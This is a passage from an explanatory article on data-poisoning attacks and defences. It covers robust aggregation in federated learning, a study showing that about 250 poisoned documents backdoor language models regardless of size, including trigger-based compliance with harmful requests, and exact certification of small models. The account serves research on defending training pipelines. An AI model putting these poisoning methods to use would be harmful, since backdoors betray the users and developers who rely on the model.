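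Choudhary and colleagues argue that the computational obstacle is fundamental. They show that, for one family of inputs, any fast robust averaging method also gives a fast way to approximate the direction of largest variance. But they also cite approximate methods that take about n²d steps for n clients and d parameters. With 100 clients and 1.7 million parameters, that is 17 billion steps, which take seconds, so a system of this size did not need the blocks.

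Two years later, some of the same researchers published RandEigen, a filter that works on whole vectors, in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025). It finds the direction by a fast randomised approximation, in time roughly proportional to nd. It stops when further rounds make little difference, so the server does not need to know the variance of honest updates in advance. Its error bound does not depend on the number of parameters. In the paper's tests, RandEigen countered ten attacks, including HIDRA, and reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points when nobody attacked. The proof covers corruption rates below 1/12, though the filter still worked at 20 per cent. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (2026) instead projects the updates into a much smaller space before averaging, which makes existing methods orders of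 magnitude faster with competitive accuracy.

Lee and colleagues caution that such a bound only limits how far an attacker can push the average in one training step. An attack might still reach its goal through many small pushes that each stay within the bound.

### A constant number of documents

Language models train on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker would need. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard training set had about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

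The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded output. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 for every model size by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

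The table compares this count with the two budgets from theory. It treats the training text as documents of 1,680 tokens each, the average length of the poisoned documents. The last row uses 0.1 per cent, the share assumed in an earlier study of language models.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Equivalent documents, n | 7.1 million | 155 million |
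| Poisoned documents that sufficed | 250 | 250 |
| √n | 2,700 | 12,400 |
| ηn, with η at 0.1 per cent | 7,100 | 155,000 |

The attack theorem is consistent with a count far below √n, because a few changes are enough to cause some failures, as with the filter that has to see one copy of a newsletter. The same is probably true of a trigger phrase that never occurs in genuine text, because adding clean documents gives the model no examples of what should follow the phrase. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. The √n attack also inserts only examples that the true source could have produced, whereas these documents ended in gibberish.

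Further experiments gave similar results. The researchers continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Putting many poisoned examples in the same training step made the attack less efficient. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned a safety-trained model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

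The known defences against targeted poisoning give no useful protection at this scale. The random subset that Gao and colleagues propose could hold only about 6,200 of the 155 million documents if the chance of including a poisoned one is to stay below 1 per cent. That is roughly ten million tokens, far too few for a useful language model. The general error bound for targeted attacks, η times the VC dimension, is informative only if it is below 1. The VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least about its number of parameters, which puts the bound above 20,000 here.

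### Exact certificates for very small models

At the other extreme of size, researchers can now calculate the worst attack exactly. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write the attack, training and testing as one optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The unknowns are which examples the attacker alters and how, the model's parameters after every training step, and the final predictions on test data.

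A standard solver computes a lower and an upper limit on the worst possible damage. Each attack it finds gives a lower limit. Solving an easier version of the problem, without the whole-number requirement, gives an upper limit. When the two limits meet, the solver has proved that no attack does more damage than the worst one it found. If time runs out first, the damage still cannot exceed the upper limit.

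The tested models were all linear, with about ten parameters, and were trained on 80 to 320 examples. In one test, the attacker could change labels in a set of 100 artificial points in two classes. Within an hour on eight processor threads, the solver found the exact worst case for up to five changed labels, but not for six. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. In another test, an attacker who altered 50 of 320 values in a medical data set could prevent training from converging.

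Earlier certification methods, which approximate each training step, are faster and can handle larger models, but on these small data sets they could not guarantee that any test prediction was correct. The exact method does better, but each certificate applies only to one set of starting parameters and one order of the training examples. A model with 13 billion parameters has about a billion times as many unknowns at every step.

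### Which assumption failed

The failures of the cleaning rules on text and of spectral signatures on images both come from how the inliers are distributed. Genuine film reviews are so spread out that harmful points fit among them, and genuine image features vary so much in a few directions that the variation hides the attack. SPECTRE fixes the second problem only if the attack leaves some detectable separation between poisoned and genuine features.

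The experimenters supplied the corruption rate in the spectral tests, so it caused little difficulty. In practice, a defender who guesses too low could leave enough poisoned images for a backdoor to work. Suppose an attacker poisons 500 images of one label, but the defender expects 250 and removes 375. At least 125 poisoned images remain, and in the tests of Hayase and colleagues a backdoor made with that number worked 63 per cent of the time. The rate is even harder to guess for web text. A trainer who discarded the most suspicious 1 per cent of documents would throw away 1.5 million to remove 250 poisoned ones, even if the ranking put all 250 near the top.

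For the language models, average error was the wrong measure of harm. The trigger almost never occurs in ordinary text, so a model with a backdoor can have the same average error as a clean one. An attack can therefore succeed even when a theorem that bounds the average error holds.

HIDRA succeeded even though these three assumptions held. The server knew the corruption rate and the variance of honest updates, and the attack increased exactly the error that the theorem bounds. But the theorem covers a filter that examines whole vectors, and the server ran a different algorithm because that filter was too slow.
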